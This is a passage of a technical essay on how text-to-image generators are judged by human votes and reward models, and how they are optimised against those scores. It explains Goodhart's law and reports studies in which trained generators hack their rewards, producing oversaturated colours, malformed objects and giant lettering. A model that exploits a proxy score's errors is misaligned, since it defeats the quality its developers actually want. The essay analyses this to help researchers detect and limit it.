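| Liang and colleagues' judge | 61 | 0.83 |

ImageReward did little better than chance. Benchmark drift may be part of the reason, since the model was trained on the much cruder images of 2022 and 2023. The test was also somewhat unfair to all three reward models, because they were trained on overall preferences while the experts judged only looks. The 61 per cent in the last row covers only the pairs on which that judge named a winner, so the judge's lead over HPSv3 on single pairs is less certain than it appears in the table. Its advantage in ranking generators is much clearer, because random errors on single pairs largely cancel there.

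### What goes into a vote

A vote combines how attractive a picture is, how well it fits the prompt and any defects the voter notices. Combining these would do no harm if the same generators did best on all of them.

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rate realism and faithfulness separately, each from 1 to 5, for images made from COCO captions. Three of the four generators came out in exactly opposite orders:

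| Generator | Realism | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 |

A preference vote would have to put one of the three first, and the winner would depend on how much weight voters gave each property. These generators are long obsolete, but smaller conflicts persist in newer ones. In the automatic scores by Liang and colleagues, Z-Image scores higher than its faster version, Z-Image-Turbo, for following prompts (7.65 against 7.26 out of 10) but lower for how good its images look (2.44 against 2.67 out of 5).

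The proposal's defenders can reply that we want voters to weigh such things, just as a person choosing a flat gives one answer after considering rent, light and distance. The reply works if voters have taken in both properties. But they can notice a dramatic orange sky instantly, while they need several seconds to count four bicycles and three cows. Liang and colleagues warn that strongly stylised pictures can win human comparisons on first impression. They see the same bias in ImageReward, which tends to reward vivid colour and high contrast even in pictures with distorted limbs.

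Their own judge separates defects from looks. Experts picked 180 reference pictures, three for each of six quality levels in ten subject areas. The VLM compares a generated image with references from the same area, starting in the middle of the scale and moving up or down depending on the result. If the image's anatomy or structure is worse than a reference at some level, the image can't reach that level, however attractive it is. This rule makes sense for a hand with six fingers but could be too strict for a surreal painting, where the distortion may be intentional.

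### How far voters agree

A generator can win 60 per cent of comparisons because everybody slightly prefers it, though their choices vary from picture to picture, or because 60 per cent of people always prefer it and the other 40 per cent always prefer its rival. The rating gap is 70 points in both cases. The rating describes the first group quite well, but in the second group the higher-rated generator is always the wrong choice for two fifths of the people.

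To tell the two apart, researchers need several votes on the same images and a record of who cast them. Otani and colleagues looked for such evidence in 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from 2017 to 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation, and only four of those stated how many people rated each sample. None reported how much the raters agreed.

They then measured agreement themselves with Krippendorff's alpha,

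$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among ratings of the same image and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. For images from COCO captions it was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for faithfulness. For DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts with rare words and misspellings, it was only 0.13 and 0.19.

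These are ratings, and choosing between two images is usually easier than rating them. Still, the low figures for DrawBench matter because only difficult prompts now separate strong generators from one another.

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness. Otani and colleagues ran the same task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with different entry requirements. For realism, alpha was 0.11 among adult workers with a good record on the site and 0.53 among those with its "Master" status. The first group rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's pictures 3.81 on average, while the Masters rated the same pictures 2.65. The two groups' ratings of real photographs hardly differed, so the gap between real and generated images was about twice as large among the Masters. A website where anyone can vote can't screen its voters this strictly.

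Other disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which screening wouldn't and shouldn't remove. A few researchers have tried to predict individual preferences instead of average ones. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a VLM to summarise a person's taste from a handful of their choices, then gives the generator that summary along with the prompt. With four choices from a new user, the adapted generator beat the original, Stable Cascade, 76 per cent of the time. Some of that gain could come from changes that everybody likes, so a stricter test would compare each person's images with those made for somebody else. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead personalises the scoring of images, using a model to write separate criteria for each user.

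Personal rankings need a lot of data. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* offered each visitor a personal ranking of generators after 30 votes. Even if all 30 votes were between the same two generators, the margin of error on a 50 per cent win rate would be about 18 percentage points either way, or 130 Elo points. Thirty votes spread over a dozen generators would show very little about anyone's taste. Learning a person's taste from the pictures they choose is more promising, because a single choice can reveal a liking for muted colours that applies to images from every generator.

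### When the question changes

The Artificial Analysis arena asks voters to choose the image that best represents the prompt. Taken literally, this is a question about faithfulness, but the arena presents its results as rankings based on human preference. Voters may well ignore the exact wording and choose the image they like, in which case nobody can tell whether a given vote reflects faithfulness or preference.

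The wording of a rating form can affect the results. In a trial by Otani and colleagues, one form asked about overall quality with generic labels, and another asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real. Agreement between raters was 0.18 with the first form and 0.39 with the second. On the match between image and text, clearer labels raised agreement from 0.07 to 0.26. The Gecko study found that the choice of rating template can change which generator ranks first.

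People answer a precise question more consistently, but "which do you prefer?" is appealing because it is vague. A more precise version would ask about realism, faithfulness or looks instead of overall preference.

Whether raters can call a tie also matters. Liang and colleagues asked their experts about looks and faithfulness in separate sessions, and allowed ties only for faithfulness. If a prompt asks for four white bicycles, both pictures may show them, so a tie is often the correct answer. A rater forced to choose would probably pick the more attractive picture, and that vote would count as evidence of faithfulness. For looks, they required a choice so that even slight preferences would register. As a result, some of those choices are close to random, which limits how well any judge can score.

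The number of prompts and raters can also affect the result. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their 1,000 COCO captions and found that the ranking of the generators often changed by chance. They suggest more than 100 prompts in one passage and more than 500 in another, while many of the papers they surveyed used fewer than 100. Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs for matching the caption when each image had only a few ratings, but not when they averaged many ratings.

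### Votes that go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model gives each generator a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although even one careful voter can produce such a cycle.

Suppose the bicycle prompt produces three pictures. A is the prettiest and gets five of the seven atoms right, B is a little plainer and gets six, and C is plainer still and gets all seven. A voter chooses the prettier picture unless the other has at least two more atoms right. A then beats B, and B beats C, because each pair differs by only one atom. But C beats A, because it has two more atoms right. If everyone voted like this, the model would give the three pictures equal ratings and predict a 50 per cent chance of either picture winning each contest, although the outcome of each is certain.

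Averaging over thousands of prompts and voters probably hides most of these circular preferences, and they can hardly matter when a generator trails the leader by 400 points. They are more likely among generators with similar ratings, where people pay the most attention to rank. A leaderboard's operators could check for them by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the rate their ratings predict.

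Model rankings change with the type of task. In Li and colleagues' image-editing tests, GPT Image 1 ranked seventh at basic edits and second at combining several source pictures, while Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 ranked second at basic edits and seventh at combining pictures. A single rating for either model therefore depends mostly on how many tasks of each kind went into it.

### Letting a model cast the votes

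Li and colleagues had VLMs cast the votes in those tests. They first compared asking a VLM to score each image separately with showing it both images and asking which is better. Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on human votes about generated images rose from 49.1 to 60.5 per cent when it was shown both images. Two other open models improved by 6.5 and 11.2 points. Repeated runs also agreed more often, with alpha rising from 0.73 to 0.86.

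One explanation is that a VLM's standard shifts when it scores images separately, as people's standards do when they give marks out of ten. Comparing two images avoids this, but the VLM can favour whichever image comes first. Li and colleagues therefore present every pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the VLM picks the same image both times. Otherwise they record a tie.

They don't let the judge declare a tie. When they did, it called a tie on nearly 40 per cent of the pairs where people had a clear favourite and got only 54.9 per cent of those pairs right, compared with 83.9 per cent when it had to choose. Liang and colleagues, however, report that VLMs tended to report faults that weren't there when they had to name a winner without a reference picture. The two findings are compatible if these false faults change when the images swap places, because the double check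 would turn those verdicts into ties, though it wouldn't remove a false fault that appears in both orders.

Li and colleagues put the most emphasis on agreement with Arena. For seven image editors, the ranking from pairwise votes had a correlation of 0.86 with Arena's, compared with 0.36 for separate scores. These figures don't isolate the effect of comparing pairs, because the separate scores came from GPT-4.1, mostly in other teams' papers, and the pairwise votes came from Qwen3-VL. Seven editors is also a small sample. Even the pairwise ranking puts GPT Image 1 two places higher than Arena does.

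For images made from a prompt, 60.5 per cent is also modest. UnifiedReward, a specialised reward model, reached 67.0 per cent on the same votes when it compared pairs. Changing the format makes a general VLM a better judge, but it still often disagrees with people on single images.

### Why people should have the last word

The best argument for the definition is that people make images for other people to look at. Researchers also treat human judgment as the final authority when they test other measures, and it is hard to think of a standard that could overrule it. When people's judgments of realism in an experiment by Stein and colleagues did not match FID, the researchers attributed the mismatch to a flaw in FID.

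That argument supports human judgment more than it supports preference. The participants in that experiment judged whether an image was real, which is a question with a right answer. Raters who check atoms also answer questions with right answers. A vote between two pictures also depends on what the voter wants and how long they look.

How much weight a choice deserves also depends on who makes it. A shop owner who needs a picture of four bicycles might quickly pick the prettier of two candidates, then notice that it shows only three and change their mind. Defenders of preference can say that only the second choice counts, and define the better image as the one people would choose after looking carefully and with their purpose in mind. This definition is much more plausible, but a stranger's quick vote is only indirect evidence of which image meets it.

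Pick-a-Pic's votes come closest to measuring whether an image matches what the prompt's writer wanted, because the voters had written the prompts themselves, although many were probably just playing with a free tool. HPSv2's annotators had to guess what somebody else had in mind. Arena has far more votes than either, and its leaderboard is a reasonable starting point for someone choosing a generator for everyday pictures. A shop owner who needs a certain number of bicycles in an image would still have to check the count.

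## How a generator is optimised against a score

Developers use scores to rank finished generators, to choose which picture a user receives, and to retrain a generator so that more of its pictures score well. In the last two uses, the score becomes a measurable proxy for the quality the developers want, and its errors matter more as the optimisation gets stronger. The weakest methods only search among pictures the generator can already make, while the strongest change its weights until it makes pictures it would not have made before.

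### Searching without retraining

Best-of-N selection draws N images for one prompt, each from different starting noise, and keeps the one with the highest score. *ImageReward* (2023) tested its reward model this way, on sets of 9, 25 or 64 candidates. Human judges preferred the reward model's picks to random ones 77 per cent of the time, and to CLIP's picks 69 per cent of the time. The drawback is that 64 candidates take 64 times as much computation as one.

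Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, search more efficiently by adjusting the starting noise $\varepsilon$. They use generators that turn noise into an image in a single step, which makes it easy to calculate how a small change in the noise would change the score. The program then repeats the update

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\Big[K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)\Big]$$

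where $G$ is the generator, $c$ the prompt, $\eta$ the step size, and $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ the reward models and their weights. The term $K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \|\varepsilon\|^2/2$, with $d$ the number of values in the noise, is highest when the noise has about the length that random noise normally has. It depends on nothing but length, so it can't rule out noise with an unusual pattern. Partly for that reason, Eyring and colleagues stop after about 50 updates, which take 20 to 50 seconds. They don't want the best possible noise, because it would probably exploit mistakes in the reward models.

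One demonstration replaced the reward models with a score for how much of one colour the image contained. A car in the picture changed colour first and then the background began to change, but the image didn't turn into a plain coloured rectangle. Leaving the generator's weights unchanged limits the damage a bad score can do, but it doesn't remove the score's biases. Mannering and colleagues, for example, made faces more attractive by adjusting the noise.

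### Sending the gradient through the sampler

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change if any pixel changed slightly. It can also calculate how each pixel depends on the generator's weights. Together these give the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise the score. FD-loss works the same way, but uses a distance between sets of images instead of a score for each image.

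A diffusion model runs its network perhaps 50 times per image, and the gradient calculation has to go back through every run. That takes a great deal of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control. *ImageReward* avoids this with a method called ReFL. The sampler runs normally to a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, then jumps straight to the network's estimate of the clean image. The program scores that estimate and adjusts the weights through the single step that produced it. Estimates from earlier steps are too rough to use. They all score badly up to about step 15, and the scores reliably separate good pictures from bad ones only after step 30. Between these updates the program continues ordinary training on captioned images, which slows overfitting to the reward model. People preferred the tuned model's images to those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 59 per cent of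 comparisons.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) carried the calculation back through all 50 steps, using a method called DRaFT. They found that going back through only the last step gave the most reward for the computation. Another version repeatedly adds noise to the finished picture and denoises it, then includes the gradients from these repeats to make the gradient estimate steadier. *ImageReward*, however, reports that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results. The difference may be because Clark and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen. Developers can also scale down the added weights to get a generator partway between the original and the trained one.

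A method that raises a score faster also starts exploiting the scorer's errors sooner. DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the first reinforcement learning method for this purpose, but its images eventually became nearly identical to one another.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Some scores have no gradient. GenEval, for example, counts boxes around objects, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the count the same. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) mentions one solution, which is to use a differentiable substitute for the score. Another is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score of each image the generator produces.

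Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is which slightly cleaner image to move to. The reward $r(x_0,c)$ comes only at the end. It is hard to calculate how probable a finished image is, because countless noisy paths lead to it. But each step draws from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so the probability of a single step is easy to calculate. Their method, DDPO, follows the gradient

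$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

which makes every step on the way to a high-scoring picture more probable. The program first subtracts the prompt's average reward, so steps towards below-average pictures become less probable.

This kind of learning depends on occasional success. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The model improved on this prompt because training also included other animals and activities, and some of what it learned from them carried over.

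Flow-matching models present another obstacle. Their usual samplers add no fresh noise, so a given starting point always leads to the same picture and there are no alternative decisions to compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at every step and correct the direction of travel to compensate, which leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. The program then draws a group of images for each prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

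$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their values of $A$ are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more probable and those that produced the first two less probable. A cap removes any benefit from changing a step's probability too far in one round.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 when it was trained with GenEval's own checks as the reward. Some of that gain is real skill, since accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 13 to 48 per cent even though the training prompts specified two to four. But the audit by Kamath and colleagues showed that GenEval's detector rejects many correct pictures, so a generator that scores 0.95 has probably also learned to draw objects in a way the detector recognises.

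### The penalty for leaving the original model

So far nothing stops training from sacrificing everything the score doesn't measure. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, an idea they took from language models. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\big)$$

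where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the one in training, and $\beta$ the price of each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x|c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\, e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

When one image scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4, if $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, if $\beta = 0.1$. Any image that the original model could produce can still appear under the penalty, but one that it would almost never make needs a very high score to become common.

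The divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to calculate as the probability of a single image. Fan and colleagues instead add up the divergences at each denoising step, and this sum is never smaller than the true value. Each step compares two bell curves of equal width, so its divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. The penalty therefore grows as the new model's predictions move away from the original's.

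Liu and colleagues measured what this buys. They trained on GenEval with and without the penalty, then scored images from a separate set of prompts with ImageReward and with DeQA, a network that rates technical quality:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

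The penalty preserved nearly all the technical quality without lowering the GenEval score, though training took longer. When the model was trained on PickScore instead, quality held up with or without the penalty, and the penalty preserved variety.

Black and colleagues trained without a penalty, citing evidence from language models that one may work no better than stopping training early. They picked by eye the last version of the model before its images deteriorated. Liu and colleagues disagree, and their table supports them, since their models trained with and without the penalty have the same GenEval score but very different quality. This isn't conclusive, because the unpenalised model's images may have looked better when its score first reached 0.95. The penalty remains in use, for example in the training loss of *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement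 Learning* (2026).

### Learning from finished pictures

The reinforcement learning methods above need a record of every noisy step. DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DiffusionNFT*, needs only finished pictures and their scores. The program converts each score to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture, then adds noise to the picture just as in ordinary training. With one setting fixed at 1 for simplicity, the loss is

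$$r\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta) - v\|^2$$

where $v$ is the true direction between image and noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ the previous model's prediction and $v_\theta$ the new one. The expression $2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$ is the new prediction's mirror image on the other side of the old one. Suppose the old prediction is 0 and the true direction is 1. For the best pictures ($r=1$) the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 1, and for the worst ($r=0$) when it is −1. For an average picture it is lowest at 0, so the model stays the same.

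The bad pictures are essential, because training only on the good ones made the model collapse. Zheng and colleagues raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 was low because guidance was switched off. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path and so need fewer steps to produce an image.

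Diffusion-DPO learns directly from pairs of images that people have compared, without a separate reward model. As *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains, it starts from the same objective of reward minus penalty. Rearranging the ideal solution above gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

so a model's own probabilities imply a reward. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant, because both images in a pair share a prompt. The probabilities of whole images are still out of reach, so the method uses denoising errors instead. If $\mathcal{L}^w$ is how much worse the new model is than the original at denoising the winning image, and $\mathcal{L}^l$ the same for the losing one, the loss is

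$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\mathcal{L}^w - \mathcal{L}^l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between $\mathcal{L}^w$ and $\mathcal{L}^l$, so it can fall even as the model gets worse at both images. With $\beta = 1$, if training raises $\mathcal{L}^w$ from 0 to 1 and $\mathcal{L}^l$ from 0 to 3, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its remedy is to weaken the push away from the losing image whenever that push would raise the winning image's error.

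Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of image pairs, so it can't keep producing new pictures that exploit a scorer's mistakes. Any flaws in the votes on those pairs still carry over to the trained model.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind this effect, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Two of them are easy to illustrate with numbers.

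An imperfect score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose the quality of a generator's images follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. If we draw 16 images and keep the best using a score that measures quality perfectly, its expected quality is 1.77. With the noisy score, the winner's expected score is 2.50, because scores are more spread out than quality. On average half of that is error, so the winner's expected quality is only 1.25. The score overstates the winner's quality on average, but the winner is still far better than a random image, whose expected quality is 0. Drawing 1,000 images and selecting with the same noisy score raises the winner's expected quality to 2.29.

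Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give the general rule for normal distributions. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the share of a very high score that is real quality is

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

In the example this is $1/2$. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, it would be $1/10$, and the best of 16 would have an expected quality of 0.56. Among the very highest scores, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero, but quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

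*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Anyone who knows the variances can correct the estimate from 2.50 to 1.25. But the correction here halves every score, so the same image still ranks first and the 
picture is no better.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Let $s$ be an image's colour saturation and let its true quality be $2s - s^2$, which rises to a peak of 1 at $s = 1$ and then falls. Suppose every image in the scorer's training data had $s$ below 0.5. Quality always rises with saturation in that range, so the scorer learns that more is better and ranks all those images correctly. An optimiser that reaches $s = 3$ gets a very high score and a quality of $6 - 9 = -3$. No test on images like the training data would have revealed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,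 2026) describes the general process, in which strong optimisation moves outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered.

The choice of method matters a great deal here. Suppose the original generator's images have a mean saturation of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 16 images has a saturation of about 0.43, and selecting it raises average quality from 0.43 to 0.67. Selection is unlikely to go wrong because the generator makes almost no images with a saturation above 0.6.

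Training can go much further. If the score is $s$, the ideal solution with a penalty of weight $\beta$ shifts the mean to $0.25 + 0.01/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.04 brings the mean to 0.5, with an average quality of 0.74, and a $\beta$ of 0.013 brings it close to the best value of 1. At 0.0036 the mean is about 3, well past the best value. The penalty therefore helps only if $\beta$ is set correctly, and the score can't be used to choose $\beta$ because it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

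Choosing the best of $N$ images produces a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 images. Moving the mean saturation from 0.25 to 3 produces a divergence of 378 nats. To reach that divergence by selection, we would need to draw more than $10^{164}$ images.

### Causes and adversaries

A score can also rely on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, a problem called causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from text, where longer answers may be better because they are more informative. A reward model therefore learns to favour length, and training then makes answers longer but no better. Similarly, skilled portrait photographers often blur the background, so an image scorer trained on their work might reward blur, but blurring the background of a badly lit snapshot doesn't improve the lighting.

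*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines adversarial Goodhart as an attempt to game the proxy. A developer who tunes a generator to the habits of a leaderboard's voters would be one example. Another is the search in *AdvFD* for a noise pattern that lowers FID. Nobody intends this in ordinary training, but gradients can lead a generator to the same weak points in the proxy.

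### What heavy tails change

In the first example, large errors are very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have a heavy tail, a few enormous ones can dominate the top scores.

The first example gives a rough picture if we suppose that one image in 1,000 has a glitch that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its quality. A set of 16 images rarely includes a glitch, so the expected quality of the top-scoring image is still about 1.23. A set of 1,000 usually includes at least one, and a glitched image then always gets the top score. The expected quality falls to about 0.97, so searching more images gives a worse result. With a truly heavy tail, there are always rarer and larger errors to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if independent errors have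 a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the top-scoring outputs falls back to the overall average.

The penalty for diverging from the original model doesn't prevent a generator from exploiting errors in the score. For example, the original model might make a certain image once in a million attempts, and that image might score 1,000 points too high. A new model that makes it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, would have an average score about 10 points higher but a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, some models can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence while being no better than the original.

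Results can be even worse if the errors depend on quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest, and optimisation drives expected quality to its minimum.

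Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. This makes enormous errors less of a worry, but image reward models may differ, and light tails do not prevent the saturation problem.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Kwa and colleagues give one set of conditions under which a noisy score wastes some effort but does no harm. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected quality without bound.

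Independence is the doubtful condition, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate it. An image scorer's errors depend on visible features that training can change, such as colour, contrast and style. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula shows how much dependence is tolerable. Quality rises with the score as long as $a + c$ is positive, which it must be if quality varies more than the error. If $a + c$ is negative, ordinary images with higher scores are already worse on average, so a developer could discover the fault before training.

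Capping the score stops a few enormous errors from dominating, but it doesn't protect image quality by itself. GenEval scores can't exceed 1, yet training on GenEval without a penalty still ruined the images' technical quality.

Whatever the tails look like, optimisation is also harmless while it stays among images that the score ranks correctly, even if the score is wrong everywhere else. In the saturation example, the score ranks images correctly up to $s = 1$, twice as far as the scorer's training data reached. The score keeps rising past $s = 1$, so developers can find that point only by checking the images some other way during training.

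## Training against one score

A score usually rises when developers train a generator on it, so measures they didn't train on provide more useful evidence. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the generator Janus-Pro, each on a single reward, and tracked eight scores during training. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so the study is better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion models, but diffusion and flow-matching models trained on similar rewards have developed many of the same faults.

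Training lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of three rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, or a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Four of the eight tracked scores concern looks or preference (HPSv2, the LAION predictor, PickScore and DeQA), three concern the match with the prompt (the detector, the fine-tuned VLM and VQAScore), and UnifiedReward covers both.

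### What each reward did to the pictures

Each copy improved mainly on scores that resembled its own reward. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION scores but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned VLM did the reverse. PickScore didn't rise steadily under any reward, even HPSv2. PickScore and HPSv2 both learned from people's choices between images, so if training on HPSv2 had produced images people like more, both scores should have risen.

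Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced vivid backgrounds and saturated, unrealistic colours. Training with the detector or the fine-tuned VLM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, where they are easy to find. All the rewards led to malformed objects, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The scores of the copy trained with HPSv2 collapsed soon after step 1,200.

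Diffusion models show similar effects. Clark and colleagues found that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 made its pictures more colourful but less photorealistic. *E-GRPO* (2026), which trains flow-matching models, says that using HPSv2.1 alone leads to oversaturated pictures. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a picture optimised for the newer HPSv3 scored highly but still broke specific requirements in its prompt. The paper also reports that standard reward models often overvalued bright light, high contrast and compositions centred on people.

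Rewards for accuracy have their own side effects. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, using a program that reads the text in the picture and compares it with the request. Without a penalty for diverging from the original model, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93, but technical quality, measured by DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 0.92 and quality was 4.06, though they still saw reward hacking on certain prompts.

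*GDRO* (2026) describes how FLUX.1's pictures changed as the same training method pushed its rewards higher. As the text score went from 0.87 to 0.95, the lettering became gigantic and the rest of the picture lost detail. As the GenEval score went from 0.85 to 0.89, the pictures turned into almost flat drawings. Large letters are easier to read and flat shapes are presumably easier to detect, so the scores rose slightly, but the gains weren't worth the damage to the pictures.

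### Whether rewards notice malformed objects

To find out why defects survived every reward, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people judged one to be clean and the other to have visible defects. A scorer is correct on a pair if it gives the clean image the higher score, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy (%) |
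|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

With 202 pairs, 53 per cent is indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION predictor's 42 per cent is unlikely to be bad luck, so it probably gives higher scores to pictures with some feature that malformed pictures tend to have. Perhaps busy, detailed pictures score well and also contain more that can go wrong.

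The detector's 58 per cent is similar to HPSv2's result but has a different cause. The detector mostly misses the defects. It tied on 143 pairs, and when it did score the two images differently, it scored the clean one higher about three times in four. HPSv2 never tied, and it scored the defective image higher 94 times. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both pictures the maximum score, while HPSv2 gave the clean one 0.280 and the defective one 0.299. During training, a tie does nothing to discourage a defect, but a higher score for the defective picture encourages it.

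### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table, ArtifactReward, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It is an ordinary VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used without retraining and given a carefully chosen question. They began with a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and tried it on about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure collected the wrong answers, used a language model to identify their causes, and rewrote the question accordingly. It kept the best versions and repeated the process. One optimised question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate surreal elements.

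The score is the share of the yes/no probability that goes to "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.75. ArtifactReward had some advantage on the 202 pairs because Hong and colleagues had tuned it on the same kind of images, but it still scored the defective image higher in 39 pairs.

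They then added it to each of the earlier rewards and repeated the training. The pictures had fewer defects and more natural colours. Combining HPSv2 with the detector had only partly worked. The tracked scores improved more steadily than with either reward alone, but HPSv2 still dominated, and the saturated colours and malformed objects remained. We would expect this from the 202 pairs, since neither reward reliably penalises a malformed object.

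### Better and worse at the same time

Hong and colleagues describe their results as pervasive reward hacking, but many of the trained models also improved. They tested two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B), on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates every image, and the overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1.

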